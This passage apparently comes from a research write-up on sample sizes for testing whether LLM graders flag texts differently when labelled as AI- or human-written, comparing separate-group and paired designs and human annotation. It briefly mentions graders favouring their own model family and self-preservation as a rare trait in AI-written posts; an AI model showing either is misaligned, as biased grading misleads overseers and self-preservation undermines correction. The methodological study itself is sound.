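where p₁ and p₂ are the two flag rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the label has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the formula gives about 680 texts per group, or nearly 1,400 in total.

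Grading the same texts under both labels requires fewer texts than grading a separate group under each label. Separate groups differ by chance in how many suspicious-looking texts they contain, and this difference can hide an effect of the label or be mistaken for one. When every text appears under both labels, those differences cancel, and only the texts whose verdict changes provide evidence. Suppose the grader flags 7% of the texts only under the AI label and 2% only under the human label. About 280 texts are enough to detect this five-point difference. If those figures are 10% and 5%, the difference is still five points, but detecting it takes about 470 texts.

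The number of changed verdicts is therefore a better guide to a paired study's power than the number of texts. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of 370 requests, but only 26 verdicts changed in a typical comparison, so they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if at least 78% of the changes went in the same direction. In the example with 280 texts, about 25 verdicts change, 78% of them in one direction, which is right at this limit.

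This design needs more texts to detect favouritism than to detect suspicion, because favouritism is a difference between two differences. If the two graders disagree on 15% of the texts, detecting the three-point preference in the table takes about 650 texts from each family.

Researchers can use one human label on a text to check every grader under every byline, but they need far more labels than the minimum of 15 that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets for its software. At a true rate of 10%, 15 texts would contain only one or two real cases. For a trait as rare as self-preservation on Moltbook, which PropensityLabs put at 0.7% of posts, even 300 random texts would contain about two. Researchers can have annotators label a larger share of the flagged texts and adjust the weights afterwards. They still need to include many texts that no grader flagged, to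 find cases that all the graders missed.
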